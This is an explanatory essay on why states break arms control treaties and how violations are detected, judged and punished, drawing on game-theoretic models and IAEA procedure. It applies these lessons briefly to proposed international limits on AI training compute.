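# When states sign arms control treaties and do not comply: enforcement, its failures, and what they imply for limits on AI computing power

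## What arms control treaties require and how a member can break them

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit how many weapons they hold, which kinds they may build, or activities such as testing. Some treaties abolish a whole class of weapon, while others only cap the numbers. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recounts the classic account of why rivals would sign one. In 1961, the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that rational nuclear adversaries could use agreements to make war less likely, limit the damage if it came, and spend less on preparing for it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) also includes gaining an advantage over the rival among the purposes of negotiation, along with disarmament and stability, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of these purposes at once in its 1972 treaty on missile defences.

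A state normally becomes a party to a treaty, and so legally bound by it, by ratifying the text or acceding to it later. (People often call parties "signatories.") *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) surveys the rules on weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It points out that the international system has no supreme body with authority to impose sanctions on a state that fails to comply. The consequences for a party that cheats therefore depend on what other states are willing to do.

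A few treaties come up again and again in the history of enforcement:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which undertake to negotiate towards disarmament, and bars every other party from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that those other parties do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its system of accounting and inspections goes by the name of safeguards.
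- The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and their use, and obliges parties to destroy any stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors.
- The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, include the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, and New START, which capped long-range nuclear forces.

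None of those missile treaties is still in force. New START expired in February 2026, and for the first time in decades no agreement between the United States and Russia capped their long-range nuclear weapons (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). At the end of September, they still had no nuclear arms control treaty of any kind between them (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

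### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft's article on who should judge violations, defines monitoring as gathering data that bear on an obligation, and verification as a judgement, made at the political level, on whether a party is meeting that obligation. In practice, an inspection team may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because the team sees one place at one time, while a government may also have satellite images or other intelligence.

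Enforcement is what other states do to deter, punish or reverse non-compliance. Dunworth also counts help as enforcement, since a state that has failed to pass the laws a treaty requires may just need someone to train its officials or draft the legislation. The harsher measures in the same range are public shaming, the suspension of privileges and sanctions.

Non-compliance is also a broad term, covering any failure to do what a treaty requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans the use of chemical weapons and also requires parties to submit certain information by certain dates. Ifft grades violations by seriousness. Many are technical or unintentional, such as a missed deadline or a mistake by a commander who misunderstood the rules. Others have little substance but become politically important once the press or a legislature takes them up. The serious ones have military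 significance and could alter a strategic or regional balance. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties singles out only "material breach", which it defines as repudiation of a treaty or violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose.

The ability to build a forbidden weapon is usually not a violation. Ifft observes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. Not every violation is planned for gain, either. When a party deliberately breaks an agreement because it expects to gain, this is called defection. It is the hard case for enforcement because training and legal advice will not prevent it.

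### Four ways to fail a treaty

A government can break a treaty in secret while appearing to comply, so the other parties' first difficulty is detecting the violation. The Soviet Union cheated this way under the Biological Weapons Convention. After revelations about the Soviet programme, the United States, Britain and Russia set up a special three-way process, which Roberts (2001) describes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, an essay on how states respond to violations.

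In open defiance, a government breaks the rule publicly and dares the other members to respond, so they don't need inspectors to discover the violation. Germany at first concealed its violations of the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles, but later rearmed openly. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), dates these violations from 1919 to 1935.

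Obstruction lies between the two. A government turns inspectors away, delays them, or keeps them out of particular buildings. Other states can see the refusal, which may itself break an obligation, but they still lack proof of what it conceals. Governments have obstructed inspections even at great expense. O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, described Iraq as preferring tremendous economic losses to inspections and disarmament.

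Most arms control treaties also contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave lawfully after giving notice. Dunworth lists withdrawal among the lawful means of enforcement and gives the American exit from the INF Treaty as an example. Withdrawal becomes a problem when a government cheats first and then leaves, because it escapes future inspections after acquiring the forbidden capability. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, is the standard case. Ifft describes how a state could do something similar without cheating, by using a lawful, peaceful nuclear programme to get close to a bomb, withdrawing, and then building one quickly. Many specialists regard this as a loophole in the NPT, but the state would have broken no rule before leaving unless the intention itself counts as a breach. Ifft doubts that it does as a general principle. The treaty banning nuclear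 tests, for example, prohibits only the explosion and not the preparations for it.

A state that never joined a treaty cannot violate it, however dangerous its weapons, because the treaty does not bind it. The Marshall Islands brought proceedings at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, alleging that they had failed to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament. Dunworth notes that India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction but were not parties to the NPT, and so did not have that treaty's obligation. Britain was the only one of the nine that had both joined the treaty and accepted the jurisdiction. The case against Britain failed too, because the Court found no dispute between the two countries at the time of filing. Staying out of a treaty can still have consequences. Roberts points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits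 selling non-members certain chemicals that industry needs. This puts pressure on them to join, but they have not violated the treaty by staying out.

### The label "rogue state"

Politicians and journalists often call the worst offenders "rogue states", an American phrase. *Rogue States* (Frakes, 2023), a history dissertation, traces the idea to the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations, whose officials came to see state-sponsored terrorism, regional aggression and the spread of WMD as a single threat, with Libya, Panama and Iraq as its first examples. The Clinton administration made the idea official policy and applied it to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. *Setting Boundaries* (Saunders, 2006) found the phrase in the record of the US Congress once in 1987 and 77 times in 1999. The State Department switched to "states of concern" in June 2000, but George W. Bush's administration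 switched back. After the attacks of September 2001, Bush named Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil".

Critics objected above all to which countries were on the list. Robert Litwak, a former official of the US National Security Council, asked why it included Cuba, which was neither developing WMD nor supporting terrorism, but left out Pakistan and Syria, which had links to terrorism. According to the Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive*, he attributed this to domestic and diplomatic convenience, because Cuban-American voters had influence and Washington needed Pakistan and Syria for other purposes. O'Sullivan complained that the term "rogue state" had no objective criteria and implied the countries were beyond rehabilitation, which left punishment as the only policy. Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, thought the term had always been of doubtful analytical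 use. Many European governments would not adopt it.

Even Litwak, whom Saunders quotes, granted that the "rogue state" label rested on real external behaviour for every country but Cuba. Roberts judged in 2001 that rogue states, not the major powers, were responsible for the most egregious non-compliance. That was a reasonable reading of the 1990s, but it does not hold for the longer record. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the ABM Treaty, though it later corrected the breach, and Russia deployed a missile that the INF Treaty forbade. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists both under cheating. The label also fits badly with treaty law, because its criteria ignore which treaties a government has joined. It is more useful to ask what a state promised, what it then did, and how much the difference mattered. This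 approach covers both Russia's missile and North Korea's bomb, but not an unpopular government that keeps its commitments.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, did the founding work on what should follow a violation. He wrote *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* in 1960 as a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and presented his argument to a wider public in January 1961 in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" The debate at the time over a ban on nuclear tests was mostly about how to detect a secret explosion. Iklé thought detection was only half of the problem, because even certain discovery would not deter a government that expected to discourage, evade or absorb the reaction of others. Iklé (1960) distinguished four kinds of consequence that a violator might fear, and Roberts sets out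 Iklé's assessment of them.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because public anger seldom turns quickly into political or military changes that hurt the violator, and the public forgets.

Iklé saw a role for economic and political sanctions by the injured country, but he predicted that they would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also doubted that governments would keep them up. The injured country has other business with the violator and may not want to risk that over a past violation.

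*Military measures that restore the situation.* The injured country does whatever it would have done had there been no agreement: it resumes its own tests, say, or builds the weapons it had given up. This sounds like a fair response, and Iklé showed why it is a poor deterrent. A cheat who goes undetected gains a lead. One who gets caught returns to where things would have stood without a treaty. Iklé summed up the cheat's view of the bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". (The bet is less attractive to a government that values the treaty for its own sake, because restoration costs it the treaty. It does nothing to stop one that signed intending to cheat.)

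A violation may convince the injured country that it faces an aggressor. That country may then abandon negotiated restraint and arm itself more heavily than it would have done without any agreement, which could leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé put most of his hope in this prospect. But countries that threaten this response must be ready to bear a larger defence burden and risk a sharper arms competition, which he called a "double sacrifice", and a would-be violator may reasonably doubt that they will.

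Iklé was thinking of two hostile blocs and one treaty. Forty years later, Roberts counted more than 30 arms control measures that the United States had joined, many with specialised compliance bodies. He found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime, and concluded that the problem had hardly changed even though the setting had changed fundamentally. Treaties with many members had made it less obvious which country a violation injured. Arab and other Middle Eastern parties to the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Scholars also disagree about how far fear of punishment explains compliance.

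A violation leads to these consequences only through a series of decisions. A government first decides whether cheating is worth the risk. If it cheats, others have to notice, and a body with standing, such as the IAEA's Board of Governors, has to make a formal finding. States then have to agree on a response, often in the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. They may impose sanctions, offer inducements, or use force, and the violator may meanwhile withdraw from the treaty. The remaining members decide whether the treaty still protects them. Dunworth describes the procedures inside treaties as a compliance "ladder", which runs from consultation and fact-finding up to penalties, and which works only while states have the institutions and the political will to continue. A violator who can stall the process at an early step can therefore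 avoid the later ones.

### Limits on computing power

Some researchers and officials want to apply this kind of treaty to artificial intelligence by limiting compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a typical proposal would forbid or monitor runs above some threshold. Supporters fear what very capable systems might do in the hands of a hostile government or beyond anyone's control. They focus on compute because developers have made AI more capable in large part by training it with more compute, and because chips, unlike algorithms but somewhat like enriched uranium, are physical objects that few firms can make and that an inspector can count. A party could fail such a treaty in the same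 ways as any other: by hiding a data centre, by exceeding the threshold openly, by turning inspectors away, or by giving notice of withdrawal once it had collected enough chips.

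## Why a state signs and then cheats, and how large a penalty would stop it

Training and legal advice can cure an unintended treaty breach but not a deliberate one. In the 1990s, two schools of lawyers and political scientists disagreed about which kind is more common, and therefore about how much enforcement treaties need.

### The managerial school

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose, and offered three more common explanations for noncompliance. The first is ambiguous language. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the periphery of the national territory, and it was arguable whether a radar 400 kilometres from the border met that requirement. The second is a lack of capacity. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half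 of the members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. The third is that some obligations take years to carry out, so a state judged partway through can look less compliant than it is.

Chayes and Chayes also explained why states would comply when nobody forces them to. Officials are short of time, so they follow an existing rule rather than keep reassessing whether following it is worthwhile. No state has to sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and long negotiations adjust the text to suit the states it will bind. Officials also feel obliged to obey the law. The article cites the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which there was a serious question of whether to comply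 with an inconvenient commitment.

If this is right, sanctions address the wrong problem, and they are also costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Chayes and Chayes preferred to settle disputes about what a treaty means, give technical and financial help, and make each party's conduct visible to the others. The other members then press a suspected violator to explain itself. They rebut its excuses one by one until it must either conform or defy the treaty openly, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. A treaty also does not need perfect compliance. American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit, and American presidents in the 1980s sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations without making any serious move to leave those treaties.

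Scholars call this the managerial approach, and many treaty bodies work this way. *Compliance control* (Brunnée, 2007), a chapter in a book on human rights, environmental and arms control treaties, found strong elements of it in the practice of virtually all the treaties the book covers. But Chayes and Chayes made an exception for "egregious" violations, which matter most in arms control. They also presented the general tendency to comply as an assumption that nobody can verify. They asked, for example, how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

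### Depth of cooperation

The best-known reply, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), accepted that compliance was generally good but denied that this made enforcement unimportant. It compared the managerial school to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts in music funding did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign and may avoid those that would need enforcement.

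The difficulty of the music corresponds to the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A party gains little by breaking a shallow treaty, so a weak penalty is enough to deter cheating. Keohane's forty cases fit this account as well as they fit the managerial one, because governments that avoid inconvenient commitments will seldom have to decide whether to honour them.

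Chayes and Chayes had partly anticipated the point, writing that states may settle for a looser agreement when they doubt that others will comply. They thought a loose agreement could lead to a stricter one. Downs and colleagues replied that the incentive to cheat grows as the rules get stricter, and that there was very little evidence that states move to stricter agreements without better enforcement.

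Downs and colleagues illustrated the argument with a model of tariffs. Two countries each charge a tariff of 100 percent. Each would rather keep its own tariff high whatever the other does, but both gain if both cut, so they agree on an equal reduction. If one cheats, the other returns to the old tariff for a set number of periods. A larger cut raises the benefit of the treaty, but it raises the temptation to cheat faster, so a deeper treaty needs a longer punishment. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, which means that a benefit one period from now counts for 95 percent of the same benefit today. A 5 percent cut then needs two periods of punishment. Even if the punishment never ends, the countries cannot sustain a cut larger than 37.19 percent.

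This kind of punishment has a ceiling because it only takes away the treaty's benefits. Losing one unit of benefit in each of the next two periods amounts to a loss of 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 1.85 units, in today's terms. Losing one unit in every future period amounts to 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or 19 units. So if one period of cheating gains a country more than 19 times what the treaty gives it per period, the threat of ending the treaty will not stop it. The exact percentages come from an invented pair of economies and don't apply to missiles, but the ceiling is more general and applies to the response Iklé called restoring the situation.

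*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) counts as enforcement anything that offsets the gain from cheating, including economic sanctions, a cancelled loan or a halt to talks on an unrelated subject. The harm to the violator must be at least as large as its gain from the violation, but the penalty does not have to resemble the offence or compensate the victim.

Downs also reported a test of the theory on fifty multilateral environmental agreements signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic law. The correlation between depth and strength of enforcement was 0.74. The enforcement school would predict this, but the evidence is modest. Downs called the measure of depth crude, and only ten of the agreements had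 definite penalties. Governments that care a lot about a problem may also write both strict rules and strict penalties, even if the rules don't depend on the penalties.

The 1998 article is more convincing when it argues that rare punishment is equally consistent with enforcement being effective or irrelevant. Members of the managerial school often noted that treaty bodies hardly ever punish anyone, but a threat that works does not have to be carried out.

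Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but the limits were hard to check and compliance was poor. In 1978 they began to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, and compliance rose to nearly 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes emphasised that shipping authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasised that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule was both easier to check and more expensive to break, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

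### Evidence from arms control

Many agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were shallow. The interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based intercontinental missile launchers at existing levels, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. It allowed both sides more missiles on submarines and did little to restrict improvements in quality. SALT II, signed in 1979, required real reductions in launchers but permitted a 40 percent increase in land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Downs and colleagues calculated that total nuclear weapons could rise by 50 to 70 percent by 1985. The limits largely matched what the two governments already planned to build.

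Later agreements are harder for the enforcement school to explain. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and the START agreement cut warheads by about 40 percent, but neither had formal penalties. Downs and colleagues admitted that such treaties exist, but questioned whether these were as deep as they looked, because their depth was measured against the behaviour of a Soviet political system that had since disappeared. This answer does not work very well for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet government signed four years before the country broke up. It also makes the theory hard to refute, since one can explain away almost any deep treaty by saying that the signatory had changed its mind about what it wanted. A better answer is that penalties need not be written into the treaty. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai takes the evidence of Downs and colleagues to show that each side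 complied with some of these agreements partly because it expected punishment for any dramatic violation.

Downs and colleagues used the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example of a deep treaty that was violated. It limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. According to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*, Japan kept ten capital ships and had to abandon fourteen others that were incomplete or still being planned.

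The parties cheated repeatedly. The United States converted two battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, each of which weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit for such conversions. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Downs and colleagues also list the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than announced and carried 18-inch guns instead of 16-inch ones. The *Yamato* does not really belong on the list, because Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

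Ambiguity explains some of this. The treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification", which left room for argument about Japan's works on the Pacific islands it administered. Its definition of tonnage was also partly artificial. The blog Naval Gazing (2018) explains that the negotiators measured a warship fully equipped for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water, a condition no ship was ever in. But that definition cannot explain a cruiser that was 20 percent too heavy. Inability to comply cannot explain it either, because a navy that can build a large cruiser can also build a smaller one. Downs and colleagues were therefore right to treat these violations as deliberate.

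It is less clear that the violations made the treaty a failure. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, count it among the successes because the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The British Admiralty expected to detect large excesses in tonnage but not small ones. The parties seem to have mostly kept the limits that others could check and cheated on those that others could not. But the political scientist Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics prevented an effective response to many of those it knew about.

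### How detection and punishment combine

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state's decision to cheat depends on its chance of getting caught and what it would then lose. State B could arm itself, and state A wants to prevent this. In each period the two divide a disputed prize worth 1, which could stand for territory or influence. Without a deal, B tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or responds with a costly action such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Under a deal, A gives B a more generous share and B promises not to arm, but B can still invest in arms secretly. If the investment succeeds, everyone can see the new weapon. If it fails, A might still find out that B tried.

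Suppose first that B admits no inspectors, so that A relies on satellites, spies and intercepted messages. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal can then hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where

- δ is the discount factor, as in the tariff model;
- λ is the chance that one period of secret investment produces the weapon;
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not produced it;
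- k is what one period of investment costs B;
- W is the total value of B's present and future prospects once it has the weapon;
- V is the value of B's prospects if A catches it without the weapon and the deal ends;
- S is the surplus from the deal, meaning the total value of the prize over time, 1/(1 − δ), minus what A and B would get between them if the deal ended.

The condition comes from comparing B's two options. If B complies, the most it can expect from the next period onwards is V + S, because A would rather end the deal than hand over more than the whole surplus. If B cheats, it loses k now. It then gets W if the cheating succeeds, which happens with probability λ. If the cheating fails, B gets V if A notices and V + S if A does not. Compliance requires the first option to be worth at least as much as the second, and rearranging gives the inequality. The right-hand side is the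 temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the surplus B puts at risk, multiplied by the chance that cheating ends the deal.

This helps with the dispute between the two schools. Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes as claiming that a high probability of discovery would deter a potential violator whatever the prospect of sanctions. But in the inequality τ multiplies S, so if B loses nothing when the deal ends, S is zero and even certain detection has no effect. Harsher punishment lowers V, which helps deter a state that might get caught early, but its effect is limited because Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that already has the weapon can bargain from its new strength.

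### A worked example

Let δ be 0.95, so the whole prize is worth 20. Suppose the deal saves the two states S = 4, a period of investment costs k = 0.2, and the weapon would improve B's prospects by W − V = 16, which is most of the prize.

Take a slow weapons programme, with λ = 0.1. The temptation to cheat is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 16 = 1.32. By cheating, B puts 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 4 = 0.38 + 3.42τ at risk. The deal holds if this is at least 1.32, which requires τ to be at least 0.94/3.42, or about 0.27. A therefore needs to catch only a little over a quarter of B's unsuccessful attempts.

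A faster programme, with λ = 0.25, raises the temptation to 3.6. B now puts 0.95 + 2.85τ at risk, so τ has to reach about 0.93 for that amount to match the temptation. The table also shows the results for a deal with half the surplus.

| Surplus S | Chance of success per period λ | Temptation to cheat | Detection τ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.60 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
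| 2 | 0.25 | 3.60 | no level is enough |

If A catches half of the unsuccessful attempts, S, the amount B stands to lose, must be at least 2.5 to deter the slow programme and 6.1 to deter the fast one.

These comparisons hold S fixed while λ changes. That is reasonable if the absence of a deal means conflict, because S is then the value that the conflict would destroy. But if A would instead tolerate B's arming, the only saving from a deal is the expected cost of B's investments, k/(1 − δ(1 − λ)), according to the appendix by Coe and Vaynman. With the numbers above, this is about 1.4 for the slow programme and 0.7 for the fast one. A therefore has much less to threaten B with if it would tolerate the weapon, and less still when the programme is fast.

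Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring has no harmful side effects, some level of it will always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The last row of the table may seem to contradict this, but they assume that each period is short, so that B has only a small chance of success before A can react. With S = 2, even perfect detection works only if λ is below about 0.14. In practice, a period is roughly the time other states need to notice a violation and respond. If many governments have to agree on the response, this could be months or years, and a quick programme might well succeed first. Their result is therefore weakest in the cases where a violation would be most dangerous.

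### When inspections expose a state to attack

If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can raise τ by letting inspectors in. But inspectors may learn other things, such as where B keeps its best weapons or how poorly it has defended a base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Inspections must reveal enough to convince A that B is complying, but not so much that A would do better to attack.

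A deal with inspections therefore has to satisfy a second condition as well as the earlier one (with τ now standing for detection with inspectors present, and with S and V adjusted for the advantage that inspections give A in a conflict):

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is what A would get from a conflict with B after B has opened itself to inspection, and V is what B would get if the deal collapsed after B had expelled the inspectors. The left-hand side adds what A could get by exploiting the inspections to what B could get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. The 1 is the prize for the current period. If the sum is more than the whole prize, no division of the prize will keep both states in the deal.

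In the same example, suppose that conflict without inspections would leave A with 14 and B with 2, so conflict destroys 4 of the 20 and W is 18. Inspections can then raise A's value from conflict to about 16.6 with the slow programme before a deal becomes impossible, but only to about 14.2 with the fast one. A deal on the fast programme is therefore possible only if inspections are nearly certain to detect cheating and expose very little.

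The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, requires inspectors to visit a few large plants. A ban on turning existing material into bombs would require access to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Limits on things with civilian uses, which would include data centres, also tend to need closer inspection. The trade-off also depends on how many other secrets a state has. A country with a free press and civilian-owned plants reveals less by admitting inspectors than one where the army runs everything.

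Coe and Vaynman found governments in several periods worrying about what inspections would reveal. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would show how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that if France learned of this, it would stop relying on Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a freeze of nuclear forces in their 1964 talks, but by 1972 satellites let each side count the other's launchers without inspectors.

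The INF negotiations are the best evidence, because the weapons stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either. The later plan gave inspectors access to one production facility, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing details of permitted ones. Both sides accepted that some violations might go undetected.

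In the same negotiations, Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections less to protect military power than to hide waste and incompetence. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can always say that inspectors are spies, so their objections do not prove that the danger is real. Coe and Vaynman's cases cover arms races that account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore came up in important negotiations, but those talks might have failed even without it.

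### Domestic politics and misjudgement

Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single decision-maker, but the people who decide to cheat may not be the ones who suffer the penalty. Iraq's rulers, for example, could accept enormous economic losses because most of these fell on other Iraqis. A penalty that is large compared with a country's national income may therefore be small for its leader.

Leaders may also prefer weak penalties when they write a treaty. Downs and colleagues used this idea to explain why the postwar trade rules were poorly enforced. In their account, governments wanted free trade most of the time but knew that in a recession they might want to protect an industry whose support they needed. They therefore chose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when it mattered to them. Nobody has shown that arms control negotiators think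 like this, though a government that wants to be able to break a treaty later would have the same motive.

Domestic opponents of cheating can also help prevent it. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) argues that an international institution is likely to change a country's behaviour only when the country's supporters of compliance can win with the institution's help but not without it. If that is right, the same treaty could restrain one government and have no effect on another that faces identical penalties.

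Domestic politics also blurs the managerial school's distinction between inability and unwillingness to comply. Downs pointed out that governments partly choose their own capacity, because they decide how much money and supervision to give the officials who carry out a treaty. They may also leave a clause vague on purpose and later use the vagueness as an excuse. If other members respond to every failure with money, governments have less reason to comply. Technical help is still the right response to a country that really cannot comply, but other governments cannot always tell which countries those are.

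A more basic limitation is that Coe and Vaynman assume both states know all the values in the inequality, including how A will respond. Under this assumption, a government never signs a deal that it will later want to break, so the model explains why arms control agreements are rare much better than it explains why parties violate them. Violations need a further explanation. The weapon may have become easier to build since the signing, or new leaders may want different things, as happened in Germany and Japan in the 1930s. The government may also misjudge what others will see and do.

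The Soviet Union may have misjudged how the United States would respond to its illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk. It had earlier built other radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and Chayes and Chayes report speculation that this was a test of the American response. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to put the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. This time the United States objected for years and made progress on future arms agreements depend on the issue, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to remove the radar. If the speculation is right, the lack of reaction to the earlier radars led the Soviet government to expect a weaker response to Krasnoyarsk than it got.

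In the basic model, A sometimes misses a violation but never wrongly suspects B of one, though real states can make that mistake too. Coe and Vaynman say that a few false alarms would not change their results, but that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because B might be punished even if it complied. Downs recommended that states demand more evidence before they punish, and then punish more heavily, so that a mistaken accusation does not set off a series of retaliations. But a leader who waits for better evidence looks to domestic critics as if they are ignoring a violation.

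## How a suspicion becomes a formal finding of non-compliance

Before states can punish a violator together, they have to agree that it broke the treaty, and few treaties explain how to do this. According to *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015), a study of how the IAEA handles non-compliance, most agreements have detailed rules on monitoring but little guidance on what happens once inspectors find a violation. Findlay argues that governments keep these clauses vague because they know that others may one day use them against their own country.

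### From an inspector's measurement to a vote

Under the NPT, a party without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors check the plants' accounts of this material by counting fuel assemblies, weighing and sampling material, and examining seals and cameras left on earlier visits. Sometimes the figures do not match, or a cloth wiped over a pipe picks up particles of uranium more highly enriched than anything the state has declared. Many such anomalies come from measurement errors or bad bookkeeping, so the agency first asks for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the agency can ask for more records and access, up to a "special inspection" of a place the state never declared.

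A suspicion can also start with a tip from a national intelligence service. Ifft suggests that governments could direct inspectors to suspicious sites more often without revealing how they learned of them. An unexplained tip is less credible, but inspectors would learn over time whose tips to trust.

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred, by majority vote if necessary. It then calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can cut off technical assistance and can recommend that the state's privileges be suspended, which requires a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where all members sit. Only the Security Council can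 order sanctions that every country must apply.

Findlay found that no case had followed this path. People use their judgement at each step. Inspectors decide which discrepancies to pursue, the Director General decides when to tell the Board and in what words, and the governors vote as their governments instruct them. In 2003 the agency's staff decided that they no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" when they reported a case. Findlay approves, because this keeps the staff neutral and makes the Board responsible for the verdict. It also lets the Board receive damning facts without declaring non-compliance, if it prefers not to give a verdict.

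The Board does not have to prove that a state is building a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines diversion as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". The standard agreement also lets the Board report a state when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, so a government that obstructs inspectors cannot escape a report simply by hiding the evidence. Ifft notes that in 2003 the Board reported both North Korea's non-compliance and the agency's inability to verify that no material had been diverted there.

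The Board's authority is also limited to judging whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement, which is only part of what the NPT requires. A government that designed a warhead without using any nuclear material might violate the treaty without violating the agreement. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) argues that the NPT should be judged by whether it exposes violations, because its drafters never designed it to enforce compliance. The value of exposure still depends on how other states respond. In North Korea the treaty met the paper's standard, and the agency's evidence led to action at the United Nations and to a deal with Washington in 1994.

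### Correct and complete declarations

Until 1991, inspectors mostly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, meaning that the declared material was where the state said it was. They paid much less attention to whether it was complete, meaning that the state had left nothing out. In 1990, the agency's head of safeguards described Iraq's cooperation as "exemplary", although Iraq had a secret weapons programme at the time.

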